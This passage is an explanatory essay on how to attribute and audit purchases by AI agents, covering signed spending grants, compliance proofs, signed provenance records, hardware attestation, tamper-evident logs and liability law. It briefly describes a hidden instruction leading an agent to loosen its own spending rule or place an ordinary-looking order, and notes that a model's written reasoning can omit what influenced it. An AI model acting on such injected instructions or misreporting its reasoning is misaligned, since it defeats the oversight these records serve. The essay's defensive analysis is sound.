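The $4,000 order would pass every check even if the agent had misread the requirements and the tests needed only $40 of machine time. It would also pass if another approved seller charged half as much, or if the developer had already fixed the fault by hand and no longer needed any tests. In each case, the grant to "buy test capacity under $5,000" would be genuine, and the order would fall within it.

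One of AP2's principles is that payments should rest on "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". This is too strong a claim for unattended purchases. The developer's signature is good evidence that they meant to let the agent buy this kind of thing, but proving that they intended a particular purchase is the problem of intent non-repudiation, which Surapani and colleagues consider open.

The same limit applies to human agents. A company that lets a buyer spend up to $5,000 is normally bound by that buyer's bad purchases, and its suppliers don't ask whether the directors wanted each one. A seller mostly needs to know that the agent had authority, and a signed grant can show that, though it doesn't settle who ultimately pays for a bad purchase. The grant is not enough for someone who needs evidence of the developer's own decision, such as an auditor checking that a person chose to spend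 the money.

The developer can reduce the gap by writing a narrower grant. But a grant that specifies the seller, the machine, the number of hours, the price and the time of purchase is almost the same as approving the order, and leaves the agent little to do. How narrow the grant should be depends on how much the developer would mind a wrong purchase, so a loose grant is probably fine for a $40 order.

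### Proofs that an act follows a rule

Even with a signed grant, someone must still check the agent's act against the rule, and the check may require information that the relying party shouldn't see. Two proposals from 2026 would have the agent attach a cryptographic proof that its act complies with the rule.

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) first writes the rule in formal logic. A compiler then turns the rule into arithmetic, in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A limit contributes 0 if the act stays within it and 1 otherwise.

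Suppose the rule is that the agent may buy from seller 7 or seller 9, that the price plus tax must equal the total, and that the total must be under $5,000. With *s* for the seller, *p* for the price, *t* for the tax, *T* for the total and *L* for the limit, a simplified version of the arithmetic is:

(*s* − 7)² × (*s* − 9)² + (*p* + *t* − *T*)² + *L*

An order from seller 9 for $3,700 plus $300 tax, with a total of $4,000, gives 4 × 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, so it complies. The same order from seller 8 gives 1 × 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so it doesn't comply. The agent would attach a short proof that it has values that make the result 0, and the recipient would reject any order without a valid proof. The recipient doesn't need to trust the agent or repeat its calculations. Gabbay reports no benchmarks and leaves them to future work.

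This rule wouldn't need a proof, because anyone who can see the order can check the arithmetic directly, much as AP2's verifiers do. Proofs are more useful when the check is long or the rule depends on private information. For example, a developer's company might want to prove that an order fits its remaining budget without revealing the budget to the seller.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández focus on the private case, using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They start from the premise that an agent's identity and a delegation to it aren't enough to establish that a specific request is allowed, because that may also depend on the target, the circumstances, the time and the current version of the policy. In their model, a single proof ties together the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy, so an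 attacker can't reuse it for a different request.

They built a prototype of part of this. A gateway receives the agent's identifier, a digest of its plan, a single-use number and a time, along with a proof that the plan satisfies a private policy check. The gateway itself rejects any number it has seen before. On a desktop computer, over 20 runs, the averages were:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the inputs | 62 milliseconds |
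| Making the proof | 352 milliseconds |
| Checking the proof | 309 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

That is about 0.7 seconds in total, much of which may be spent starting the programs. Nobody would notice the delay on a $4,000 order, but an agent that needed a proof for each of 200 tool calls would spend nearly two and a half minutes on proofs. One proof could cover a whole plan instead, but then more depends on the agent sticking to the plan.

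A realistic rule would probably take more computation. The prototype's check has only 531 arithmetic constraints, whereas computing the SHA-256 digest of a plan inside such a proof normally takes tens of thousands. The prototype therefore probably calculates the digest outside the proof. If so, the proof alone doesn't show that the digest belongs to the plan that was checked. The prototype also leaves out the circumstances of the request.

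Even a complete proof would not show that the agent then did what the proof covered. An agent could get approval for one command and then run another, or the situation could change before the command runs. The risk is smaller when the party that checks the proof also carries out the request. For example, a seller that checks a proof for a particular order can then fill exactly that order.

### Someone still has to write the rule

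Both papers acknowledge that a proof of compliance can be valid even if the rule is bad. Gabbay warns that a certificate does not establish that the policy was wise or that the compiler had no bugs. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note that a correct proof can authorise the wrong act if the encoded policy differs from the one the organisation intended.

Small mistakes can cause this. A developer may intend a limit of $5,000 in total but write a rule that allows $5,000 per order. Units are also easy to get wrong, even in AP2's documentation. It defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, so $5,000 should be 500000, but one of its examples sets the limit at 100.50. The example for the recurring budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If so, a programmer who entered 500000 in both places would allow a total of $500,000.

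The agent may also draft the rule. In AP2, it assembles the open mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the user for approval. A hidden instruction that the agent read earlier could lead it to propose a looser limit or an extra seller. The protection therefore still depends on human approval and has the same weaknesses, though one set of conditions is easier to check than forty orders.

However, a mistake in a rule does more harm than a mistake in an approval, because a careless rule lets through every purchase that fits it until somebody notices, rather than a single bad purchase. Gabbay suggests standard templates for common agent actions and independent review of the policies. A developer could then choose a reviewed rule for renting computing capacity and fill in the seller, the limit and the expiry time, which would leave fewer places to make a mistake.

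## How should records separate model, operator and user?

Each party should sign only what it knows firsthand. The user knows what instruction they gave, the operator knows how it set up the agent, and the model provider knows which model answered a request. If each of them makes a separate statement under a separate key, an investigator who finds a false statement can tell who made it. The signed grants and orders of a payment protocol leave out the model, the settings and whatever the agent read before it acted.

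A party can usually follow this rule by rewording a claim to match what it knows. For example, a company that hosts agents can't see which model the provider runs, so it shouldn't sign "version 5.1 wrote this", but it can truthfully sign "we asked the provider for version 5.1, and this reply came back".

### Who can sign what

| Claim | Who can truthfully sign it | How to check it | How it fails |
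|---|---|---|---|
| The user gave this instruction | The user | Verify the user's signature on the text | The agent or a thief had the user's key |
| The agent had these settings and tools | The operator | Compare the signed digest with the actual settings | The operator misreports them, or changes them mid-task |
| This model version produced this output | The model provider, or the hardware that ran the model | Verify a signature over the request and the output | The provider swaps in a cheaper model |
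| The agent read these inputs | The operator | Compare the logged digests with the original texts | The log omits an input, or nobody kept the original |
| The agent took this action | The component that carried it out | Compare its entry with the recipient's receipt | The agent acted by a route that bypasses the log |
| A person approved the action | That person, with a key the agent can't use | Verify a signature over what the screen displayed | The display was wrong, or the person didn't read it |

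The claim about inputs is usually the hardest to check, because only the operator saw everything the agent's tools fetched. The model provider can partly corroborate it, since any text the model reads has to reach the provider in a request. If the provider signs a digest of each request, the operator can't later remove a bug report from the record without causing a mismatch between the record and the digest.

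### One key for everything

Giving an agent its own key, as NIST recommends, separates its signatures from the developer's, but it does not separate the model from the operator, because the operator's software normally holds the agent's key. A record signed with that key is therefore the operator's statement, whatever names appear in it.

Suppose the agent's key signs a single record of the $4,000 order. The record names the developer as user, lists a model version and gives the developer's manager as approver. The signature covers all these fields equally, although the operator had first-hand knowledge of only some of them. The record would verify even if the manager had never heard of the order. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, points out that a record verifies the same way whether it names the true approver or someone who never held a key.

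A second signature helps only if it comes from somebody else. In Farley (2026), *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, a relying party may count another authority's statement as independent evidence only if that authority signed it and the relying party got the authority's public key from somewhere other than the record. The relying party must also have grounds to believe that the record's signer doesn't control that key. Otherwise an operator could create a second key, label it "compliance department" and use it to corroborate its own records.

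Toraman proposes that verifiers classify how two signers are related, from "same signing key" to "independent organization", with "unknown" as the default. This is sensible because having different keys doesn't prove that the signers are independent.

### Which model ran?

An operator's statement about which model it used is an unverified claim. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator signs a record of each important action, with the model's name and version in a text field. The agent's identifier stays the same when the operator changes the model. This is convenient for record-keeping, but it means the identifier can't show whether the model has changed.

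*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a security threat in which a dishonest operator could register an agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly replace its model. A digest of the model in the agent's identity document wouldn't reveal the swap, because the digest is only a label that somebody attached. Credentials for cloud workloads don't help much either, because they identify the machine or container that is running but not the model weights.

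Ramil and colleagues propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with how its declared model should behave. This might catch a crude replacement of the model, but a new prompt or tool can also change the agent's behaviour. A statistical pattern over many actions is also weak evidence about which model produced one particular order.

Provider signatures are better evidence. In Sharif's model-lifecycle proposal, the provider signs a short statement for every answer, containing digests of the request, the output and the model's weights. The provider can't then deny giving that answer to that request, and the operator can't claim that a different request produced it. The statement doesn't cover what happened next. The operator might have asked eleven times and used the answer it liked best, or changed the command before running it.

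Disputes also tend to arise long after an order is signed. Sharif recommends replacing these signing keys at least monthly and removing an old key from the public list after a further 30 days. The provider keeps the old key in its archive, so anyone who wants to check a six-month-old order needs a saved copy of the key or the provider's help.

The provider could still lie about its own model. If the operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, there is no outside provider to sign anything. In both cases, the remaining option is evidence from the hardware.

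### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which program it is running. It relies on a processor that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's owner. Suppose the company hosting the agent runs an open model this way, and the seller wants to check:

1. The processor loads the program into protected memory and calculates a digest of its code, known as the measurement.
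2. The program loads the model file, calculates the file's digest and creates a new key pair.
3. The seller sends a random number, so that the company can't reuse an old answer.
4. The program passes the random number, the model's digest and its new public key to the processor. The processor adds the measurement and signs everything with a key that should exist only inside the chip. The result is a "quote".
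5. The seller checks the quote's signature against the chip maker's certificates, and checks that the chip's firmware has no known serious flaw.
6. The seller compares the measurement and the model's digest with the values it expects.
7. The program signs its later outputs with the new key, and the seller can tie them to the program in the quote.

To know which model ran, the seller now has to trust the chip maker instead of the company. It also needs to know what values to expect. If the model is open, anyone can download the file and calculate its digest. If the weights are secret, the seller can only compare the digest with one the provider published. That comparison may show that the model changed, but not what the model is. Someone must also have read the program's source code and confirmed that it compiles to the expected measurement.

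Large models run mostly on separate accelerator chips, so the evidence has to cover those chips too. The hardware quote in Sharif's deployment record is good evidence of what was running on the day it was generated, but weaker evidence of what produced an output three weeks later.

Attackers with physical access to the hardware have more options. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from some server processors by tapping the connection to memory, and an operator with such a key could forge attestation quotes. The operator is the party the seller wants to check, but it often has this access because the machine is in its own building.

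Even perfect attestation covers only the program inside the protected area, and the software that feeds it text and carries out its commands may be outside. A prompt injection also leaves the attestation quote unchanged, because the correct program is still running the correct model, but on an attacker's text.

### How a log reveals tampering

The operator normally keeps the log of an agent's actions and could edit it after a dispute begins. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) defines a property that would rule this out. The paper is mostly about proving that a researcher's published numbers came from a real experiment, but it extends the idea to agents.

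The definition of "agent nonrepudiation" starts with a rule for which actions count, such as all tool calls and file changes. A system meets the definition for that rule if its log has an entry for every such action, tying together the agent that acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the order of events. Afterwards, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these details without a checker rejecting the log and locating the altered entry.

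This idea is narrower and more useful than older promises of non-repudiation because it concerns what happened and makes no claim about what a person intended. Keita and Homan also require that an entry exist for each listed action before the action can take effect, so instructing the agent to log its own actions isn't enough.

One way to build such a log is a hash chain, in which each entry's digest also covers the digest before it. In a toy version, each entry has a number, and its link is the remainder after adding that number to 7 times the previous link and dividing the sum by 97. The first entry uses 5 as the previous link.

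| Entry | Number | Calculation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the bug report | 12 | 12 + 7 × 5 = 47 | 47 |
| 2. Ordered machine time for $4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 + 7 × 47 = 4,329 | 61 |
| 3. Signed the commit | 31 | 31 + 7 × 61 = 458 | 70 |

When the session ends, an outside server signs the last link, 70. Suppose the operator later changes the price in entry 2 to $400. That entry's link should now be 50, but the log still has 61, so the check fails at entry 2. If the operator also recalculates the links from entry 2 onward, the last link becomes 90, which doesn't match the 70 that the server signed. Deleting entry 2 and recalculating gives a last link of 69, which doesn't match either.

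With the toy formula, it is easy to find another price that gives 61, such as $3,903. A real hash function makes finding such a substitute infeasible.

The careful operator's version also shows a small gap between Keita and Homan's definition and their construction. If the operator has recalculated every link, the check fails only at the server's signature, which shows that somebody changed the log but not which entry they changed. Finding that entry would require an outside record of the earlier links.

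An entry is supposed to include the action's output and to exist before the action takes effect, but the seller's reply doesn't exist until the agent has placed the order. So a system probably needs two entries, one before the order and one after the reply.

Missing entries at the end are harder to detect. If the operator hands over entries 1 and 2 but withholds the server's signature, the remaining links are all correct. Farley warns that the latest record is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. The remedy is a signed count of the entries, stored where the operator can't change it.

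Emirdag proposes giving the log to an independent custodian, which checks each record as it arrives and signs a receipt. The operator then can't rewrite old entries without the custodian's help. Emirdag also suggests that a gap in the numbering would be evidence of a suppressed action, but no gap appears if the recording software never captured the action and so never numbered it. Emirdag acknowledges that the operator and custodian could still collude to falsify the record.

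### A faithful log doesn't explain the act

Even a complete, untouched log shows only that the agent read the bug report before it ordered the machine time, not that the report caused the order. Running the agent again may not establish the cause, so Keita and Homan limit their guarantee to what the log recorded at the time. Emirdag's format has an optional digest of the model's reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. A matching digest shows that nobody edited that text later. But the written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the answer, so an investigator should treat it as another output rather than a reliable account of why the model acted.

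### Four proposals for agent receipts

Emirdag, Toraman and Farley wrote individual Internet-Drafts, and Emirdag's April version expired in October. Many similar drafts date from 2026. In one of them, *Agent Action Receipts*, Sahu (2026) lists several others and concedes that neither signing such records nor chaining them together is new.

Several of the drafts build on SCITT, an IETF design in which a party signs a statement and an independent log issues a receipt for it. The receipt shows that the statement is in the log. Toraman cautions that one receipt can't show that everyone sees the same history, since a dishonest log operator could keep two versions.

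The drafts differ more in which claims they keep apart:

- Emirdag separates the operator, which signs the record, from the custodian, which keeps it. The user's name is optional.
- Toraman separates the key that signed the record from the key of whoever later presents it. Toraman also insists that prior authorisation, a reported outcome and a physical effect are three different claims, and that a receipt establishes none of them.
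- Farley separates permission from performance. A receipt marked "allow" shows that a policy check let the action through, not that the action happened.
- Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, separates an effect that the controlling software observed from one that the agent's software merely reported. A yes-or-no field records whether a human really acted, and an automatic approval must be marked "no".

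Mih's approach to outcomes seems the most useful in a dispute. A record can describe an action as "confirmed" only if it includes a digest of the response. An operator that sent the $4,000 order and never heard from the seller would have to record it as "dispatched". Mih also requires records of refused and blocked actions, which would help an operator prove that its limits worked.

Emirdag and Mih use "operator" to mean different parties. Emirdag's operator is the organisation that deploys and configures the agent, while Mih's is the party for whom the agent acted, which is closer to the user. An investigator who combined these records by matching field names could blame the wrong company.

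### C2PA and the difference between signer and author

C2PA, a widely supported standard for photographs and videos, already distinguishes the signer from the author. The standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed manifest to a file. The manifest lists statements about the file, such as that a camera took it, somebody cropped it or an AI model generated it.

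The camera or editing program creates the manifest, and the certificate normally belongs to that product or its maker. If a photographer edits and exports a picture, the signature shows that the program made these statements about the file. The photographer has not signed them. A companion specification lets a named person or organisation add an identity statement and sign it with their own credential.

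Version 2 of the standard also lets the signing tool list the statements it made itself separately from those it gathered elsewhere. An editing program can then attest to the crop it performed without attesting to a caption that someone typed.

Agent records could easily copy this feature. An operator's record might list "tools available" as the operator's own statement and "approved by the manager" as one it received, so a reader would know that the approval needs separate evidence. As with other signed records, however, the signature doesn't make a statement true, and anyone can strip the manifest from a file.

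### The cost of naming the user

More detailed records make it easier to hold people to account, but they also expose more about them. If every record names the developer, every seller, log keeper and investigator can build a history of what the developer's agents do. Hiding the contents doesn't fully solve this because, as Emirdag notes, an agent's identifier, the times of its actions and their sequence numbers reveal how active it is and when. Emirdag's log also never deletes anything, and the draft leaves erasure requests to whoever runs the log.

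Emirdag's format allows an operator to replace a sensitive value, such as a name, with a plain digest, but someone can recover the value by hashing every possibility if there are few enough. A nine-digit customer number has only a billion possibilities, which an ordinary graphics card can try within seconds. Farley's format avoids this by mixing at least 16 random bytes into each hidden field before hashing it. The holder can later reveal one field and its random bytes while keeping the others hidden.

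Farley also describes a spending receipt that leaves out the organisation's name and shows the share of its budget spent only in broad bands. The bands leak a little information too. "Low" means under 25%, so a seller that receives all of a buyer's orders and sees the band change from "low" to "medium" after $1,250 can work out that the budget is about $5,000.

### China's split between identity and agent

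Agents could also be anonymous to the businesses they deal with but traceable by a court. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China built on this idea. Three of the paper's four authors work for organisations with a role in the system. The paper predates the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and reports no results from use.

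A person first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but not the person's name. The Center links that number to the public key of each agent the person registers. The agent receives a credential showing only that it belongs to a verified person, and presents proof of this to other services that ask.

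If the developer's agent used this system and nobody paid for the $4,000 order, the seller couldn't look up the developer. It would have to persuade an authority with the legal power to trace the agent, which would take two steps:

1. The authority compels the State Information Center to hand over the reference number behind the agent's key.
2. The authority compels the Ministry's service to turn that number into a name.

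Only the authority ever has both halves. A thief who broke into one of the two bodies would get only names or only agents, which is an improvement on a single database.

The protection is only institutional, since both bodies belong to the same state and He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical stops a government from compelling both. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to review a complete trace, and the system doesn't notify the person traced. Cryptographers have designed schemes that require several parties to cooperate to reveal a name, which He and colleagues concede resist abuse better.

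The anonymity is also incomplete in everyday use. A service can link all the calls it receives from one agent, and the State Information Center can link all of a person's agents to one another, though not to a name.

Accountability also has gaps. Someone can pay a stranger to register an agent, and the trace would lead to the stranger. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection to the system also share its key, so a signature doesn't show which of them acted, although their owner can still be identified. The design suits a record that must eventually lead to a responsible person, but the record would need other evidence about the model, settings and inputs.

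### A record of the $4,000 order

Suppose a company hosted the developer's agent, so that the user, the operator and the model provider were three different parties. A simplified record of the order might look like this, with each part carrying a signature from the party on its last line:

```
{
  "instruction": {
    "text_digest": "71d0...4be2",
    "allows": "test capacity, up to 5,000 USD per order",
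    "signed_by": "developer"
  },
  "setup": {
    "tools": ["code editor", "test runner", "shop"],
    "settings_digest": "c03a...88f1",
    "signed_by": "hosting company"
  },
  "model": {
    "version": "5.1",
    "request_digest": "e6b7...20cd",
    "output_digest": "19fa...d35e",
    "signed_by": "model provider"
  },
  "inputs": {
    "bug_report": "aa42...7c09",
    "price_list": "5d1e...f3b6",
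    "signed_by": "hosting company"
  },
  "action": {
    "order": "1,000 machine-hours for 4,000 USD",
    "sent": "13:20",
    "signed_by": "agent's key, held by hosting company"
  },
  "approval": {
    "human_asked": "no",
    "signed_by": "hosting company"
  },
  "result": {
    "order_accepted": "yes",
    "signed_by": "seller"
  },
  "log": {
    "entry": 2,
    "previous_link": "0b93...a61d",
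    "signed_by": "independent log keeper"
  }
}
```

The record includes the approval part even though nobody approved anything. If it were missing, a reader couldn't tell whether the company had asked no one or had lost the answer. An explicit "no" commits the company to a statement that the developer can challenge.

Four of the eight parts depend on the hosting company's honesty, but the others limit what it can falsify. It can't inflate the developer's spending limit or change the price the seller accepted. It could try attaching a genuine statement from the model provider that belongs to a different task. To rule that out, an investigator would ask for the original texts, check them against the digests, and confirm that the request contained the bug report and the price list and that the output contained the command to place this order. Somebody therefore has to keep those texts, because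 they can't be recovered from the digests.

Nobody needs to see the whole record from the start. The seller needs the developer's grant, the order and its own reply, but not the bug report. The model provider needs only the request and the model's output, and may never learn the developer's name.

If the developer had instead run the agent on a laptop, the developer would have held the agent's key and signed the setup, the inputs and the approval as well as the instruction. The record would look just as complete, but in a dispute with the developer, only the statements from the model provider, the seller and the log keeper would come from someone else.

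## Who bears the loss when an agent signs something wrong?

The user usually bears the loss, at least at first, because the law normally treats the agent's order as the user's and the seller expects payment. The user may avoid the loss if the seller should have noticed the mistake. Otherwise, the user can try to recover the money from the company that runs the agent, although its terms probably disclaim responsibility.

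According to UNCITRAL's Guide, attribution is ordinarily only the first step towards liability, and other law, such as the rules on mistake or negligence, determines who must pay. A court could attribute an order to the developer and still let the developer cancel it, or make another company reimburse the developer.

Suppose the library's tests need $4,000 of machine capacity. The agent works out the price in cents and enters 400,000 in an order form that expects dollars. The seller's system accepts the order and reserves $400,000 of capacity.

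### Charging the user

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should judge the use of AI by objective standards, based on conduct rather than anyone's state of mind, and that people should not get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with software. Under that approach, the developer couldn't object to a contract on the ground that nobody knew what the agent was doing.

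This standard is strict for contracts, but Ayres and Balkin do not want strict liability everywhere. Their standard could be negligence, strict liability or, for a trustee or other fiduciary, the highest level of care. If the agent's commit had let a thief steal passwords from the library's users, a court might ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, which would be hard to show if the developer had let the agent publish unread code.

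Charging the user also affects whether they use an agent at all. A developer who expects to pay for a $400,000 mistake will set a spending limit or buy the capacity by hand.

The main objection is that users can't inspect a model or predict its errors. UETA's drafters heard a version of this objection. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, a 1999 working-group memorandum proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final act has no such list.

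Those defences would be hard to apply to AI agents. "Unpredictable operation" could excuse almost any error by a language model, which would leave sellers with little protection. A malfunction defence might excuse too little. Under South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002, for example, an automated message doesn't count as the sender's if the system failed to execute its programming properly. That rule suits a reordering program with a bug, but a model that writes cents instead of dollars may have run exactly as its developers built it, since no line of its code specifies the right answer.

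Hijacking is a more sympathetic defence, because a stranger caused the loss. But the user chose to let an agent with a payment card read strangers' bug reports, and the seller had no part in that decision.

Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that UETA does let individuals avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and that a contract can't remove this right. The Forum, a data policy think tank, applies the rule to purchases by AI agents. This seems optimistic for the developer, because the act refers to an error "made by the individual" in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and this error came from the developer's own agent. The seller's checkout may also have shown the total before the final click, which would have been an opportunity to correct the error even if only software saw the page.

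### Charging the operator or the model provider

If another company hosts the agent, there are two disputes. Proskauer expects the user and the seller to dispute the purchase first, after which the user may seek compensation from the company that provides the tool. The Model Law does not affect that second claim.

The hosting company controls which tools the agent can use, and it could require confirmation of every purchase above $10,000. One change to its software would protect all its customers. But it doesn't know what each customer needs, and for some of them $400,000 of capacity is a normal order. It also charges perhaps a few dollars for the task. If it had to cover every bad purchase, it would have to raise its prices or stop letting agents buy things.

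The best-known ruling on automated statements, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), offers the user limited help. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, calling it "still just a part of Air Canada's website", as TinyFish quotes. But the tribunal did not consider whether a hosting company must pay when a customer's agent buys the wrong thing from somebody else, and its small-claims decisions don't bind other courts.

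The model provider is one step further away. Ayres and Balkin compare a badly designed model to a defective product, and would ask whether the provider could reasonably have reduced the risk. This argument is strongest when a model makes the same mistake for thousands of users, because only the provider can correct it at the source. It is weaker for a single order, where the provider's model returned the number 400,000 and the provider may not have known that other software would put it in a field for dollars. Product liability law also fits poorly, because US courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses under it, and the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does not cover them.

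The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he faced accusations of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim, and partly because Walters had not shown negligence. Unlike the journalist, an automated seller acts on an order at once and receives no warning that a model may have got the number wrong.

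### What the terms and payment rules do

Contracts often settle the matter before a court considers any of these arguments. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to indemnify the company against claims arising from their use. A developer who accepted such terms might have to pay the seller and, if the seller also sued the hosting company, cover that company's legal costs.

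The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find it unconscionable for these terms to put all responsibility on the user. That argument will probably work better for a consumer than for a business that could have negotiated. The Forum also describes how providers try to prevent disputes with confirmation prompts, purchase limits and logs of the agent's actions.

Payment rules may help less than users expect. US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A developer who gave the agent a card to buy capacity will struggle to call the purchase unauthorised, whatever its size. The statute refers to use by a "person", which fits software awkwardly, and a court might treat the agent's use as the developer's own. The card company could still reverse the charge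 temporarily during a dispute, but that wouldn't cancel the contract, so the seller could sue for the price.

### When the seller should have noticed

Contract law sometimes lets a party out of a mistaken bargain, especially if the other side knew about the mistake. When programs make the bargain, it is hard to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. TinyFish reports that the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs could do only what they were programmed to do. The court limited this reasoning to deterministic programs.

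Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law offers a more direct rule. It starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own automated system's output. But the other party may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The party behind the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

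The developer probably meets the first condition. Under UNCITRAL's Guide, the test is what a party in the developer's position could reasonably have expected, given factors such as the purpose of the contract and the parties' usual practice. Testing one library does not require $400,000 of capacity. The seller could reply that any mistake is to be expected because AI models are known to make them. But the drafters wrote article 8 mainly for non-deterministic systems, and it would almost never apply to them if their known unreliability made every error expected.

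The second condition depends on the seller's records. A reasonable seller would have suspected an error if this account had never spent more than $300 in a month, but would have had no reason to if the account was new and the seller often received orders of this size. The condition also covers what the seller ought to have known, so it can't defend itself by pointing out that only its computer saw the order. This makes article 8 more useful to the developer than a test based on what the seller's programmer knew, perhaps years earlier.

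The developer would usually still bear the loss from smaller mistakes. If the agent had ordered $8,000 of capacity instead of $4,000, the seller would have had no reason to notice. The same would be true if an attacker's hidden instruction had led the agent to place an ordinary-looking order. Article 8 covers interference by third parties, but the developer would still have to meet the second condition.

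Article 8 is optional, so a state can adopt the Model Law without it. The parties can also agree to exclude it, and a seller that writes its own standard terms has a strong incentive to do so. Where the article applies, it only stops the seller from relying on the order. It doesn't specify who has to prove what, and it doesn't reduce the order to the $4,000 that the developer needed.

### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

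Businesses could agree in advance, by contract, who bears the loss. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses for this purpose. The two are drafting the terms in collaboration with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute (ELI), which develops model rules. The May 2026 version is a working draft that ELI has not approved.

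The draft gives three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose a framework contract between the developer's company and the seller lets agents buy test capacity for up to $10,000 per order, and the developer has set the agent's own limit at $5,000.

| Option | An action is unexpected if | The $400,000 order | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Unexpected, because it exceeds $10,000 | If the contract stated only a purpose, an order of any size might fit |
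| B | The parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the kind of system and its purposes | Probably unexpected | The better known such errors become, the easier they are to expect |
| C | It deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Unexpected, because it exceeds $5,000 | The seller may never have seen the user's settings |

An $8,000 order is not unexpected under definition A, because it is within the contract's limit. It is unexpected under C, because it exceeds the developer's own limit. Under B it could be either. Definition A seems the fairest to the seller, which can check an order against a contract it has signed but not against settings on someone else's computer.

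A separate clause determines what happens after an unexpected outcome, and it has four versions:

- **Option A:** The order does not bind the user.
- **Option B:** The user can object promptly, and the two sides may then agree that the user isn't bound.
- **Option C:** The order does not bind the user, who must promptly notify the seller. The user may instead choose to accept the order.
- **Option D:** The order does not bind the user who gives prompt notice, but does bind one who fails to.

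The second version gives the developer little protection, because the seller can refuse to agree. The third lets the developer wait briefly and keep the order if a rise in the price of capacity has made it a bargain. The fourth also lets a user keep a favorable order by staying silent, but the seller knows the order is binding if no notice arrives. Prompt notice also reduces waste, because the seller can resell the unused capacity.

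Other clauses can make the user liable. One requires each party to set its system's parameters to match the contract, so a developer who left the agent without a limit might escape the order but still owe damages for breaching that clause. Under the strictest version of another, a company that uses an agent the contract doesn't permit bears the effects of the agent's actions, compensates the other side for its losses and can't claim that an outcome was unexpected.

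### Could the agent itself pay?

When a human places an order without authority, the seller can sometimes sue that person. This option disappears when an AI agent places the order, because software is not a legal person and owns nothing. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose to restore it with a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run.

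An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities when registering it. It would work through cryptographic keys:

1. The owners give a main key to an AI "manager", which can then act for the A-corp.
2. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100.
3. Banks and sellers check that each request has a valid signature and falls within the token's limits.
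4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the main key, the A-corp and its owners.

The law would treat anything an AI did under the A-corp's identity as the A-corp's act. The A-corp couldn't argue that one of its sub-agents had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor. The seller therefore wouldn't have to work out which of seventeen copies of a model had placed an order.

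If the developer's agent had held a token limited to $5,000, a seller that checked the token would have rejected the $400,000 order. This advantage comes from the signed limit, and a user can sign a similar grant without creating a company.

The A-corp adds a pool of money and a named owner, but the money might not be enough. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so if the A-corp had $50,000 and the seller couldn't cancel or resell the capacity, the seller could lose up to $350,000. A court could make the owners pay personally if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little capital or mixed its assets with their own. Sellers can protect themselves by asking for payment in advance. People whose passwords are exposed by an agent's code can't protect themselves this way, so limited liability is much harder to justify in their case.

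Arbel and colleagues reply that making owners pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent deters nothing. Their argument leaves out Ayres and Balkin's point that people also choose whether to use AI. Someone who must pay for unpreventable errors may decide not to give an agent a particular job.

Arbel and colleagues also argue that an A-corp's losses would influence the AIs themselves. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so capable ones would avoid acts that could cost the A-corp its assets. This might deter fraud. It would do less to prevent an agent from confusing cents with dollars, although an AI manager with assets to protect might check its sub-agents' orders more carefully.

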